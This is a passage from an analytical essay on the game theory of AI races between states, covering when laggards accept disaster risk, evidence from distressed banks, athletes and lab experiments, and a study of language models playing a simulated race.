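| 8 | practically 0 | 0.2% | 10% | 0.03% |

If only a finished AI is dangerous, states accept more risk the further behind they are, up to a limit of 10%. If AI becomes dangerous before it is finished, the risk they accept peaks when they are around two units behind and then falls sharply. A state eight units behind would refuse even a one-in-a-thousand risk, although it believes the winner takes all and is certain to lose without the gamble.

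### Deploying now or waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which a failed gamble can hurt a state that would have lost anyway. Two states compete to be the first to deploy a technology successfully, and the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level.

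In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its knowledge level. More capable versions are more likely to win, but a state understands its most capable version least, so that version is also the most likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, however, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

A state at level 2 can therefore wait, deploy a safer level 1 version, or deploy its most capable version. A laggard at level 1 has no safer version, so it must either wait or take the full risk.

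The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets $-e$, and a disaster gives both states $-1$. Stafford and colleagues call $e$ enmity and keep it between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than defeat. Their $e$ equals $W/(1+C)$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage and $C$ is the cost of disaster. For a state that believes the winner takes all ($W = 1$), an $e$ of 0.3 means a $C$ of about 2.3, and an $e$ of 0.6 means a $C$ of about 0.7. Two states that both believe the winner takes all can therefore differ greatly in how much risk they accept.

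In the paper's numerical example, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Deploying level 1 technology has a 50% chance of ending the race, in either victory or disaster. As a rough guide, a laggard that is sure to lose otherwise should deploy if its chance of winning exceeds $C$ times the chance of disaster. This means deploying if the disaster risk is below 15% when $e$ is 0.3, or below 30% when $e$ is 0.6.

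The full model puts the first threshold at about 17%. It is probably higher because the leader might cause a disaster too, which makes waiting worse than a safe defeat. At an $e$ of 0.3, the states' behaviour changes twice as the risk of the most capable version rises:

- Below about 17%, both states always deploy their most capable version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys its safer version. If the laggard caught up, both would deploy their most capable version.
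- Above about 20%, the leader waits too. If the laggard caught up, both would deploy the safer version.

So making a technology somewhat safer can make the race more dangerous. If researchers cut the risk from 21% to 16%, states that would have waited start to deploy. At an $e$ of 0.6, the states become cautious only at higher levels of risk, the overall danger peaks higher, and the leader never stops deploying its safer version. These are best cases, because Stafford and colleagues report the safest equilibrium where the model has several.

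Whether a laggard should gamble depends as much on its capability as on its hostility. Suppose that deploying brings a 10% risk of disaster and that $C$ is 1. A laggard should deploy its technology if it would win 40% of the time, but wait if it would win only 2% of the time. The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a capable laggard cuts corners if the two states are highly adversarial, while a weak or less hostile laggard waits unless it catches up. The shared risk therefore falls when a capable, hostile laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands better, but rises when a weak or only moderately hostile one does.

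Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning without cheating, and those far behind give up. The runners most tempted to cheat are those who could still win, but only if they cheat.

The pattern also appeared in versions that added a third state, removed the completely safe level, or let a disaster harm only the state that caused it. But it depends on the generous assumption that the leader's progress doesn't reduce the chance that the laggard's technology will work. If a more advanced leader could easily defeat the laggard's weapon, fewer laggards would count as capable.

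### How surely a lead wins

A laggard's prospects also depend on how much luck the race leaves. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, measure this with a number $m$, the decisiveness of the race. As in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a state's performance $k$ is its capability minus its safety level, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But the state with the higher performance no longer wins for certain. Instead,

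$$P(\text{state } i \text{ wins})=\frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i)+\exp(m k_j)}$$

A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if $m$ is 1, 73% if $m$ is 5 and 98% if $m$ is 20. Decisiveness tends to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when they are improving a technology they already understand.

High decisiveness makes cutting safety more rewarding. If two equally capable states are both completely safe, the winner takes all, and a disaster is no worse than defeat, each state has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one then accepts a 10% disaster risk to go faster, its chance of winning rises to 52% when decisiveness, $m$, is 1 and 73% when it is 10. After allowing for the disaster risk, its expected payoff falls to 0.47 in the first case and rises to 0.66 in the second.

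Of course, the other state can do the same. If we add $C$ to the model and solve it for two equal states that know each other's capabilities, both choose a safety level of

$$s=\min\left(1,\ \frac{2(1+C)}{mW}\right)$$

When $W$ is 1 and $C$ is 0, both states are completely safe as long as $m$ is at most 2. If $m$ is 10, the safety level drops to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

In this formula, the winner's advantage $W$ is how much winning matters, and decisiveness $m$ is how reliably the side that is ahead wins. A race to build the next fighter jet might have a high $m$, because engineers know roughly what more money will buy, but a low $W$, because the loser is only slightly worse off. The search for an unknown route to superintelligence might have a $W$ close to 1 and a low $m$. A winner-take-all belief concerns only $W$, so a government that holds it may still see little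 point in cutting safety if it thinks luck will decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that danger rises with decisiveness when states know only their own capabilities or nobody's. For the case where capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than an extremely indecisive one. In their simulations of that case, danger rises steeply with $m$, then falls slightly above $m = 20$.

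They see the same effect in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, American and British officials expected a bomb soon, and the work had become secret and hurried. The example fits, but the effect of decisiveness can't be separated from that of the winner's advantage, because the United States had entered the war by then and a German bomb would have been a much greater threat to it than in 1939.

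### What states know about the gap

A state can respond to its distance from a rival only if it has some idea of that distance. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the laggard gains little from cutting safety. But states cut safety sharply if they discover they are close.

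Public knowledge makes the race safer when luck matters a lot, because the first effect is then stronger, but less safe when the race is highly decisive and the second effect is stronger. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, the two effects are equal at an $m$ of about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.

If capabilities are secret, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak but don't know how strong their rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the 1950s as an example. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States, believing it was behind, rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, while the United States had 40.

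This is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning it was ahead. Building many missiles is also different from building them carelessly. The case shows that a state can badly misjudge its position, but not that the misjudgement made it accept more danger.

### When a laggard drops out

So far, taking part in the race has cost nothing, so a follower with no hope of winning could stay in. Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* adds a running cost. The paper is named after the long, desperate throw that a losing team makes late in an American football game. The follower keeps taking similarly desperate gambles until the gap is too large, then drops out.

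For a risky option that is as fast on average as the safe one, Liu's equations imply that the follower drops out at a gap of roughly

$$k^*\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}\,\ln\left(\frac{\lambda P}{c}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is how strongly luck affects risky research, $\lambda$ is the rate at which the leader's final success arrives, $P$ is the prize and $c$ is the cost of racing per unit of time. (The approximation ignores discounting and needs a prize several times the cost.) The fraction in brackets compares the prize with the expected cost of racing to the end.

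If the prize is worth 10 times that cost, the follower drops out when it is about 1.6 standard deviations behind, where a standard deviation measures how much luck in risky research would vary over the expected length of the race. If the prize is worth 100 times the cost, the follower stays in until it is 3.3 standard deviations behind, and at 1,000 times, until it is 4.9 behind. Each tenfold increase in the prize adds the same distance. A winner-take-all belief raises the value of the prize, so it makes more states that are behind stay in and gamble, but with diminishing effect.

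The distance a follower can fall behind before dropping out shrinks if the risky option is slower on average or involves less luck. A follower with no access to luck drops out as soon as it falls behind.

Liu's model leaves out the possibility of disaster, so only the financial cost of gambling deters a state that is behind. That cost may be a weak deterrent to a government that thinks its country's future is at stake. Fear of a disaster during the race would deter it more.

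### Pausing from behind

A laggard with no chance of winning might do even better to stop racing and make sure the leader knows it has stopped. The leader can then slow down and take more care without losing the race, which is safer for the laggard too.

Four conditions have to hold for the laggard to gain from pausing. The laggard can't catch up at current speeds, and the leader won't slow down enough for the laggard to overtake. The laggard also prefers a safe defeat to a disaster, and second place brings no benefits that would make it worth racing on. The laggard doesn't need to be sure that the leader will respond by taking more care, because if it loses nothing by pausing, even a small chance of that is a gain.

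The leader will slow down only if it can see whether the laggard has resumed. It must also be confident that it would still win if both resumed, and that no breakthrough during the pause could change this.

The central idea fits the earlier formula for the leader's safety level, $\Delta(1+C)/W$, which rises with the lead $\Delta$. Suppose the winner takes all and $C$ is 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If the laggard drops back until the lead is 0.4, that chance falls to 20%. The laggard would have lost either way, so it gains from falling further behind. But if it considers defeat as bad as a disaster, it gains nothing, and the third condition fails.

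The laggard probably has some chance of winning, and how much that chance matters depends on how far behind it is. Suppose the winner takes all, $C$ is 9 and the leader's AI would cause a disaster 10% of the time. The laggard could gamble on risky research, which would bring a 1% disaster risk if it finished first. If it is two units behind, it should pause instead only if pausing would cut the leader's disaster risk from 10% to below 6%. At four units behind, a cut to below 8.7% is enough, and at six units, a cut to below 9.7%. The argument for pausing is sound for laggards that are very far behind, but a laggard with a realistic chance of winning by gambling should pause only if that would make the leader much safer.

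A leader that slows down may also give the laggard a reason to start racing again. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a paused leader with a large gap of 0.6 would lose to a racing laggard only 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the laggard paused too. Yet the laggard still races unless $C$ is at least 4.2, compared with 3.6 at a gap of 0.2. The larger gap doesn't deter the laggard because, in the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and racing has no other downside. Since the laggard gains so little by racing, even a small additional downside would probably stop it.

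Secrecy is a more serious problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities undermine a mutual slowdown because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. If a leader would be slow to notice that the laggard had resumed development, it has to keep a larger lead, and may decide that pausing is too risky.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to restraint. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, which mattered more consistently than who was ahead. But the experiment had no shared danger and didn't test whether a player far in the lead would slow down.

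A laggard might also want something in return for stopping. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Each side gains from keeping the pact, so it needs no outside enforcer. It also requires much less selflessness than a one-sided pause. But when the rewards of being first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

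### Risk by distance

In most of these models, a state that is moderately behind but still able to win has a strong incentive to take risks. The models' results vary more when the states are nearly level or far apart.

| Model | Nearly level | Some way apart | Far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, with public capabilities and high decisiveness | Both cut safety drastically | Both are more careful, the laggard less so than the leader | The leader is completely safe |
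| Roussel and colleagues, with a moderate $C$ | Both race | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader pauses and the laggard races with almost no chance |
| Stafford and colleagues, with high enmity | Both tend to use a safer version | The laggard deploys its most capable version | The laggard waits |
| Liu, with a risky option no faster than the safe one | The follower takes risks and the leader doesn't | The follower takes risks and the leader doesn't | The follower drops out |

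The disagreement about states that are far behind comes mostly from different assumptions about when a gamble can hurt them. These states keep taking risks in models where only the winner's AI is dangerous and racing has no other downside. They stop in models where the attempt itself hurts them, whether or not they win.

The models also differ on close races, but for a different reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's capability, so a state can gain on an equal rival only by giving up safety. In a decisive race, giving up a little safety greatly raises its chance of winning. Tan likewise expects the fear of coming second to destroy the value of waiting. In Stafford and colleagues' model, waiting remains valuable because both states continue to learn and either may master the technology first. Two equal rivals can therefore hold back even if they are bitter enemies.

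Experiments haven't settled the question. Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a straight-line effect of race position, which can't show whether risk-taking peaks in the middle and falls again for players who are hopelessly behind.

Which model better describes a close AI race may depend on how the laggard caught up. Stafford and colleagues assume that a state which learns to build a more capable system also learns to handle less capable ones more safely. That is plausible if the laggard did the research itself. If it stole the leader's system, it might have the leader's capability without the understanding that makes a close race safer in their model.

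## Whether people and institutions facing defeat actually gamble

In race models, people take the risks their payoffs reward. Wars offer some evidence that people do this in practice, but a ruler who fights on may simply believe in the cause. Banks allow a cleaner test, because limited liability legally caps their owners' losses but not their gains, and US banks must report their finances every quarter.

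### Distressed banks become more careful

Ben-David and colleagues studied the quarterly reports of US commercial banks for 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that each include a banking crisis. They called a bank distressed if it was in the bottom tenth for both equity as a share of assets and Z-score. The Z-score compares a bank's equity and earnings with the usual swings in those earnings, which shows how bad a run of losses the bank could survive. Distressed banks were 18 to 19 percentage points more likely than other banks to fail within three years, when the average failure rate was about 2%.

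Distressed banks shrank and conserved capital, whereas a bank that wanted to gamble would offer high interest to attract deposits, lend the money out, and pay its shareholders dividends while it still could. In the earlier period, distressed banks' loans shrank by 8.7% and their deposits by 9.2% over the following year, relative to other banks. They cut dividends by 26% and slightly lowered the interest they paid on deposits. Their equity rose by about 0.8% of assets, a large change for a single year. The results were similar in the later period, except that during the financial crisis, distressed banks without government rescue money rebuilt their equity only about half as fast.

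Regulators may have forced some of this caution. A 1991 law required them to intervene early in weak banks and barred undercapitalised banks from paying dividends. But distressed banks also cut their risks in the earlier period, most of which came before the law took effect. Excluding banks under those restrictions didn't change the results for the later period.

Some banks may have gambled, gone bust and dropped out of the data. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) therefore examines failing banks in their final quarters. These banks also shrank their assets, laid off staff and stopped paying dividends. Their debts grew relative to their assets, but this was because losses used up their equity and most did not raise new equity.

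Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only average behaviour and visible risks, so some banks may have gambled while most did not. One visible risk, the share of loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, fell after banks became distressed. This is weak evidence of caution, because a bank that rolls over bad loans to hide its losses would also report a smaller share. The shrinking loan books are stronger evidence, although a bank could in principle keep its worst borrowers and drop its better ones.

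### What a weak bank still has to lose

Most of the distressed banks were still solvent. In the earlier period, a bank counted as distressed if its equity was below about 6% of its assets, which is thin but can be well above zero. Roughly four in five distressed banks survived the next three years, and a surviving bank keeps its franchise value, meaning the profits it can expect from staying in business.

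Suppose a bank has assets of 110 and debts of 100, and can take the same gamble as the broke bank, a gain of 40 or a loss of 60 with equal chance. Its shareholders have 10 if they decline and an average of 25 if they accept. Now add a franchise worth $F$, which they keep only if the bank stays solvent. They should decline if

$$10+F>25+\frac{F}{2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F>30$$

The same franchise makes a broke bank more eager to gamble, as the licence did in the earlier example. A weak bank and a broke bank can therefore behave in opposite ways, even though both have limited liability.

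In *When Gambling for Resurrection is Too Risky*, Kirti (2017) found that US insurers hit hard by the financial crisis took less risk afterwards, compared with insurers that had suffered less. They cut risk even within groups of assets that regulators treated identically, so capital rules alone can't explain the change. Kirti suggests that franchise value can outweigh the temptation to gamble, at least in some circumstances.

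Managers have their own reason to be cautious, because a chief executive is likely to lose the job if the firm has to restructure its debts. Ben-David and colleagues cite research showing that banks controlled by shareholders take more risk than banks controlled by managers. As with rulers and states, how much risk a firm takes depends partly on whose payoff guides the decision.

Ben-David and colleagues cite two studies that found banks that did gamble. Baldursson and Portes (2013) documented that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own owners and other big borrowers after markets turned in August 2007. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen (2012) concluded that US banks tend to move into riskier assets after their share price slumps, but Ben-David and colleagues object that this study did not directly compare distressed banks with others.

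A bank can often recover by being careful. Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap (2017) studied Italian banks whose profits had collapsed, and found that the roughly one third that recovered had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. A bank doesn't have to overtake anyone to survive, but a state two units behind in a winner-take-all race will almost certainly lose if it is careful and its rival keeps going. The bank study therefore suggests that institutions with a lot to lose avoid bad bets, but it is weaker evidence of what they do when caution leads to defeat.

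### Athletes and players who are behind

Competitors in a contest do have to overtake someone. Weightlifting is especially useful to researchers because athletes show how much risk they are taking when they name a weight before each attempt. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful attempt at each lift counts towards the final score.

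Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed more than 41,000 weightlifting attempts at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Allowing for their ability, athletes chose the lightest weights when they were in the lead and heavier ones as they fell behind, up to an extra 1.8 kg in sixth place, half the usual increase between attempts. The extra risk shrank further down the ranking, and below 17th place athletes took no more risk than the leader.

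Only the top three win medals, and gold medallists get most of the fame and sponsorship. An athlete in sixth place can hope for a medal, while one in 20th place has almost no chance of one but can still fall in the ranking by failing. This pattern resembles the race models in which a failed gamble hurts even a laggard that would have lost anyway.

The same athlete attempting the same weight was also at least 10% more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to psychological pressure. If people in charge of an AI programme react similarly, some accidents by a leader may not result from a deliberate gamble.

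Laboratory contests give researchers more control over the prize. In *Risk taking and investing in electoral competition*, Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck had participants compete in pairs for a prize that went entirely to the winner. The underdog had to pay more than the favourite to compete hard. Before the two decided how hard to compete, one of them chose how much luck would affect the result.

In theory, the underdog should always choose more luck. Participants in that position chose it more often the greater their disadvantage, most clearly when luck affected only the chance of winning and gave neither player a reason to change their effort. Favourites in the same situation usually chose less luck to protect their lead. When more luck would instead have discouraged the underdog from competing, favourites chose it less often than the theory predicts. Participants seem to have understood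 the direct effect of luck better than its effect on their opponent.

Earlier tournament experiments, including those by Nieken and Sliwka (2010) and Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014), had broadly similar results. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise this research as showing that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the contest is closer to winner-take-all, although this depends on the details of the contest.

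People can also be too cautious to win. In the jeopardy race game, two contestants take turns collecting resources. On each turn, a player can hold or roll. Holding keeps what they have and passes the initiative to the rival, while rolling may move them ahead but risks a temporary setback. In three experiments, players held more often than they would in the game's equilibrium. They came much closer to equilibrium when they had to commit in advance to how long they would keep rolling.

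This suggests that how a government makes decisions could affect how much it gambles. A government that reviews its AI programme after every step might stop earlier than one that committed to a crash programme from the start. Stopping early was a mistake in the jeopardy race game, but it could prevent a disaster in a race where the danger is shared.

### Volunteers in an AI race

The experiment in which pairs of volunteers played rival AI companies is closer to the race between states, at least in its scenario. Each player earned 1 unit per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game should last nine rounds on average.

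The prize was 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. A setback wiped out everything a winner or tied player had earned in the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum, and the risk was proportionally lower for players who had chosen Unsafe less often.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. Players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their taste for risk, measured by a separate choice among gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both the 90% and 60% groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The rate was 64% in a 10% group added later, so players did respond to the risk when the difference was large enough.

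The result about falling behind came from exploratory regressions covering 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if position made no difference, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. It was 0.048 in the full model that accounted for each player's first choice and 0.113 in the full model that did not.

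The pattern also depends on what happened in the previous round. The table adds up the coefficients of the model with the p-value of 0.048 to show how being one step further ahead would change a player's chance of choosing Unsafe if that chance were otherwise 50%.

| Choices in the previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | 43% |
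| The player chose Safe, the rival Unsafe | 48% |
| The player chose Unsafe, the rival Safe | 54% |
| Both players chose Unsafe | 55% |

Being ahead was associated with more caution among players who had just chosen Safe, but with slightly more risk-taking among those who had just chosen Unsafe. These estimates are uncertain, but simpler models that ignore the interactions also give no sign that players who were behind took more risks overall. One likely reason is that choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead, so many of the leaders had been taking risks all along.

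The rival's last move was a much stronger predictor (p = 0.001 and 0.002 in the two full models). If a player had just chosen Safe and the gap was average, an Unsafe choice by the rival would raise a 50% chance of the player choosing Unsafe to about 65%. Players may have wanted to keep up or to retaliate. They could have either motive when neither was behind, so this looks more like an arms race than gambling for resurrection.

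The rules make it even harder to apply the result to states. Because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, losing was sometimes the better outcome. Suppose that in the 90% group, one player chose Unsafe for nine rounds, while the other chose Safe once and then Unsafe for eight. The second player would lose by half a step and keep 16.6 units for certain. The winner would have 118.4 units but a 90% chance of losing them all, which leaves 11.8 on average. A state that fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage is in the opposite situation, because it would gamble to avoid defeat.

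The winner's prize was also 100 units in every group, so the experiment can't show whether winner-take-all stakes made anyone take more risk. Choosing Unsafe was not necessarily a bad bet, since it paid more in every round.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game for *Humans Are More Diverse*. They first reran the regression on the human data and got nearly identical coefficients, which at least rules out a calculation error in the original.

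The models' strategies differed. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, close to the human average of 56%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Human players varied far more from one another than copies of most models did.

Position in the race had no consistent effect either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when in last place. But when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because choosing Unsafe often puts a player in the lead, as may have happened with the human players. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices under any of the instructions.

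The description of the executive affected the models' choices much more than position in the race did. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested with a full range of descriptions, switching from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model's choices in such a game therefore reflect its instructions more than its response to losing.

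A language model in a simulated race may fail to identify when it is losing. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is smaller than their seven main models. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time. They didn't run the full test on the main models, so it is unclear how well those kept track of the race. Until researchers check this, simulated races between language models are a poor substitute for experiments with people.

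### An experiment that would test the claim about states

To test whether winner-take-all stakes make laggards gamble, researchers would have to vary the prize while keeping the gamble the same. They would also have to assign starting positions at random, because players who fall behind through their own choices may differ from those who get ahead. The gamble should lower expected progress, since otherwise even a player whose payoff rises linearly with progress might take it.

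An experiment could be based on the laggard two units behind, whose risky research reduces its progress by half a unit on average but makes it much more likely to win. Suppose each of two participants starts with 200 units of money, and they compete for another 100. The table shows what the laggard would gain on average under four sets of rules. In the versions that include a disaster, it ends the race and hurts both participants.

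| How players receive the 100 units | Disaster risk from risky research | What a disaster costs each player | Average gain with safe research | Average gain with risky research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes all | none | nothing | 2.3 | 20.2 |
| 50 each when level, shifting by 5 per unit of lead | none | nothing | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| The winner takes all | 10% | any chance of the prize | 2.3 | 18.2 |
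| The winner takes all | 10% | any chance of the prize and the initial 200 | 2.3 | −1.8 |

A participant who cares only about average earnings should gamble under the first and third sets of rules and refuse under the other two. If laggards gambled about equally often under all four, something other than the payoff, such as a dislike of losing, would be driving them. If they gambled under the winner-take-all rules even when they could lose their initial 200, fear of a shared disaster would restrain them less than it does in the models.

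The same design could include laggards who are one, four or eight units behind, to see whether people far behind give up, as weightlifters appear to. It could also test the argument about rulers by having one participant decide for a team and receive a bonus only for winning, while teammates bear most of the losses from a disaster.

Beliefs are harder to test, because laboratory participants know the rules, while governments have to guess what the winner of an AI race would get. Researchers could leave participants unsure whether the winner takes the whole prize or the players share it, and randomly assign them expert arguments for either view. They could then measure how much the arguments changed participants' beliefs, and whether those who came to expect a winner-take-all prize gambled more. The participants could include officials who work on AI or defence, since students playing for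 a few pounds may not respond to defeat as a government would.

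## How the incentive changes when gains from AI spread gradually

A ruler may find a gamble worthwhile without being certain that the winner of an AI race takes everything. Some of the gains may go only to the state that finishes first, while others grow as a state makes progress, whether or not it is ahead. The share of gains that must go to the winner to justify a gamble depends mainly on how bad the gamble is.

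### A payoff that is only partly winner-take-all

In this version of the example, the laggard is still two units behind, but finishing first brings no prize. Instead, each unit of progress relative to the leader is worth 0.1, where 1 is the value of the whole prize in a winner-take-all race. Risky research sets the laggard back by half a unit on average, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. Because the payoff is linear, the wider spread of results does not offset this loss.

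Now let a share $w$ of the payoff be winner-take-all and the rest linear. If the gamble raises the chance of winning from $p$ to $q$ but sets the laggard back by $m$ units, each worth $v$, it pays if

$$w(q-p) > (1-w)\,v\,m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w>\frac{vm}{q-p+vm}$$

In the example, the right side is 0.05 divided by 0.23, or about 22%. The same arithmetic applies if $w$ is a probability, so a ruler who sees a one-in-four chance that the winner takes everything, and otherwise expects gradual gains, should take the gamble.

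If each unit is worth 0.2, the threshold rises to 36%. It rises faster when the gamble sacrifices more progress:

| Average setback from risky research | Chance of winning with it | Smallest winner-take-all share at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 20% | 22% |
| 1 unit | 16% | 42% |
| 2 units | 9% | 74% |
| 3 units | 5% | 92% |

A ruler persuaded to lower their confidence in a winner-take-all outcome from 100% to 50% would therefore reject the worst bets in the table but still take the milder ones.

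### Gradual gains with a floor

Even with no prize for finishing first, the state that is behind may gamble if its losses are limited. Suppose each unit it gains is worth 0.1, but falling further behind does it no further harm. Safe research then has an expected value of about 0.04, because some results will be better than average. Risky research has an expected value of about 0.10, even though it sets the state back on average.

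If the laggard can lose another two units before its losses stop, risky research is still slightly better, but if it can lose more than about 2.3 units, safe research is better.

Diffusion can create its own floor, because a laggard that can copy or buy what the leader built a year or two ago can't fall much further behind, however badly its own research goes. The leader could also copy the laggard after a breakthrough, which limits what the laggard can win. But if copying keeps the gap within two units in either direction, risky research still has more than twice the expected value of safe research (0.09 against 0.04) for a laggard already two units behind. Easy copying therefore encourages risky research by laggards, which may be harmless or even useful if the worst outcome is a wasted budget.

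### Disasters when second place is worth something

Diffusion lowers the winner's advantage, $W$, and so reduces what a state gains by risking a shared disaster. At a $W$ of 0.2, a state still gets 80% of the value of winning if its rival wins without causing a disaster. Copying offers no protection if a disaster does happen.

If only a finished AI can cause a disaster, the condition derived earlier for a careful rival implies that the risk the laggard should accept is proportional to $W$.

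| Disaster cost $C$ | Highest risk accepted at $W=1$ | At $W=0.5$ | At $W=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 45% | 18% |
| 1 | 45% | 22.5% | 9% |
| 9 | 9% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 99 | 0.9% | 0.45% | 0.18% |

An 18% risk of disaster is still enormous. A government that expects the benefits of AI to spread widely could be very reckless if it also thought a disaster would be no worse than total defeat.

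The effect of diffusion is much stronger if the gamble can cause a disaster before anyone has finished. The laggard then puts its comfortable second place at risk as well. With $\delta$ for the chance of such an early disaster, the gamble pays if

$$\delta<\frac{W(q-p)}{1-W+Wq+C}$$

When $C$ is 0, lowering $W$ from 1 to 0.2 cuts the highest acceptable risk from 89% to about 4%. The laggard has almost nothing to lose when $W$ is 1, but when $W$ is 0.2 it risks losing the 0.8 it would get by letting a careful rival win. When $C$ is 9, the same change in $W$ cuts the highest acceptable risk from 2.0% to 0.4%.

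Roussel and colleagues plot their results only for a $W$ of 1 and 0.7, but their formulas also cover lower values. With the same capability gap and uncertainty as before, the laggard stops racing at these disaster costs:

| Winner's advantage $W$ | If the leader pauses | If the leader races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | It always pauses | 2.5 |

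When $W$ is 0.2, both states pause, even if a disaster is no worse than total defeat. The leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does, and the laggard would race only if the leader did.

A leader might race if it still believed that the winner takes all. Suppose $W$ is 1 for the leader and 0.2 for the laggard, and $C$ is 1 for both. Each state then pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. The laggard no longer has a reason of its own to start a race, but the leader's belief can still cause it to race.

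Tan's model gives a less hopeful answer. In it, the state that deploys second gets a share $S$ of the AGI's value, and a state deploys once that value exceeds

$$V=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi}$$

where $I$ is the cost of deploying and $\pi$ the chance that the AGI is safe. With the earlier numbers, a cost of 8 and an 80% chance of safety, the threshold rises only from 10 to 12.5 if the second state gets 10%, and to 50 if it gets 40%. With an equal split, neither state ever has a reason to deploy first.

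If each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the second state's share must reach about 42% before states stop deploying at an expected loss. If each would lose 400, the share must reach about 48%. Tan proposes a treaty to share the gains, but in this model the shares must be nearly equal to have much effect, because the value of coming second is a state's only reason to wait.

### First and second movers

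*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models the value of second place. Two equally capable countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. The first gets $A$, and the second gets $B$, the value of adopting the other's technology. If either country accelerates, both lose $c$ because of the added danger.

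When only one country accelerates, the careful one still comes first with probability $x$, which is below one half. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the other country does if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c$$

Suppose $A$ is 100, $c$ is 10 and $x$ is 30%. If the country that finishes second gets nothing, accelerating alone gains a country 20 and loses it 10, so both countries accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the country that finishes second gets 60, accelerating alone gains only 8, which is less than the 10 it loses, so a country that expects its rival to be careful will be careful too.

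But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still do the same, because both already face the downside of the rival's haste. That holds even when $B$ is 99, as long as coming first is worth slightly more than coming second. A high value for second place therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, and each country still needs some way to verify what the other is doing. Tan objects that the result applies to countries deciding whether to start a race, and that each now expects the other to accelerate.

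Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn returns from AI before AGI arrives. Let $h$ be the chance that it arrives in any given round, $r_1$ what each country earns per round if both are careful, and $r_2$ what a country earns if it alone accelerates. If both countries stick with their choice until AGI arrives, being careful is stable as long as

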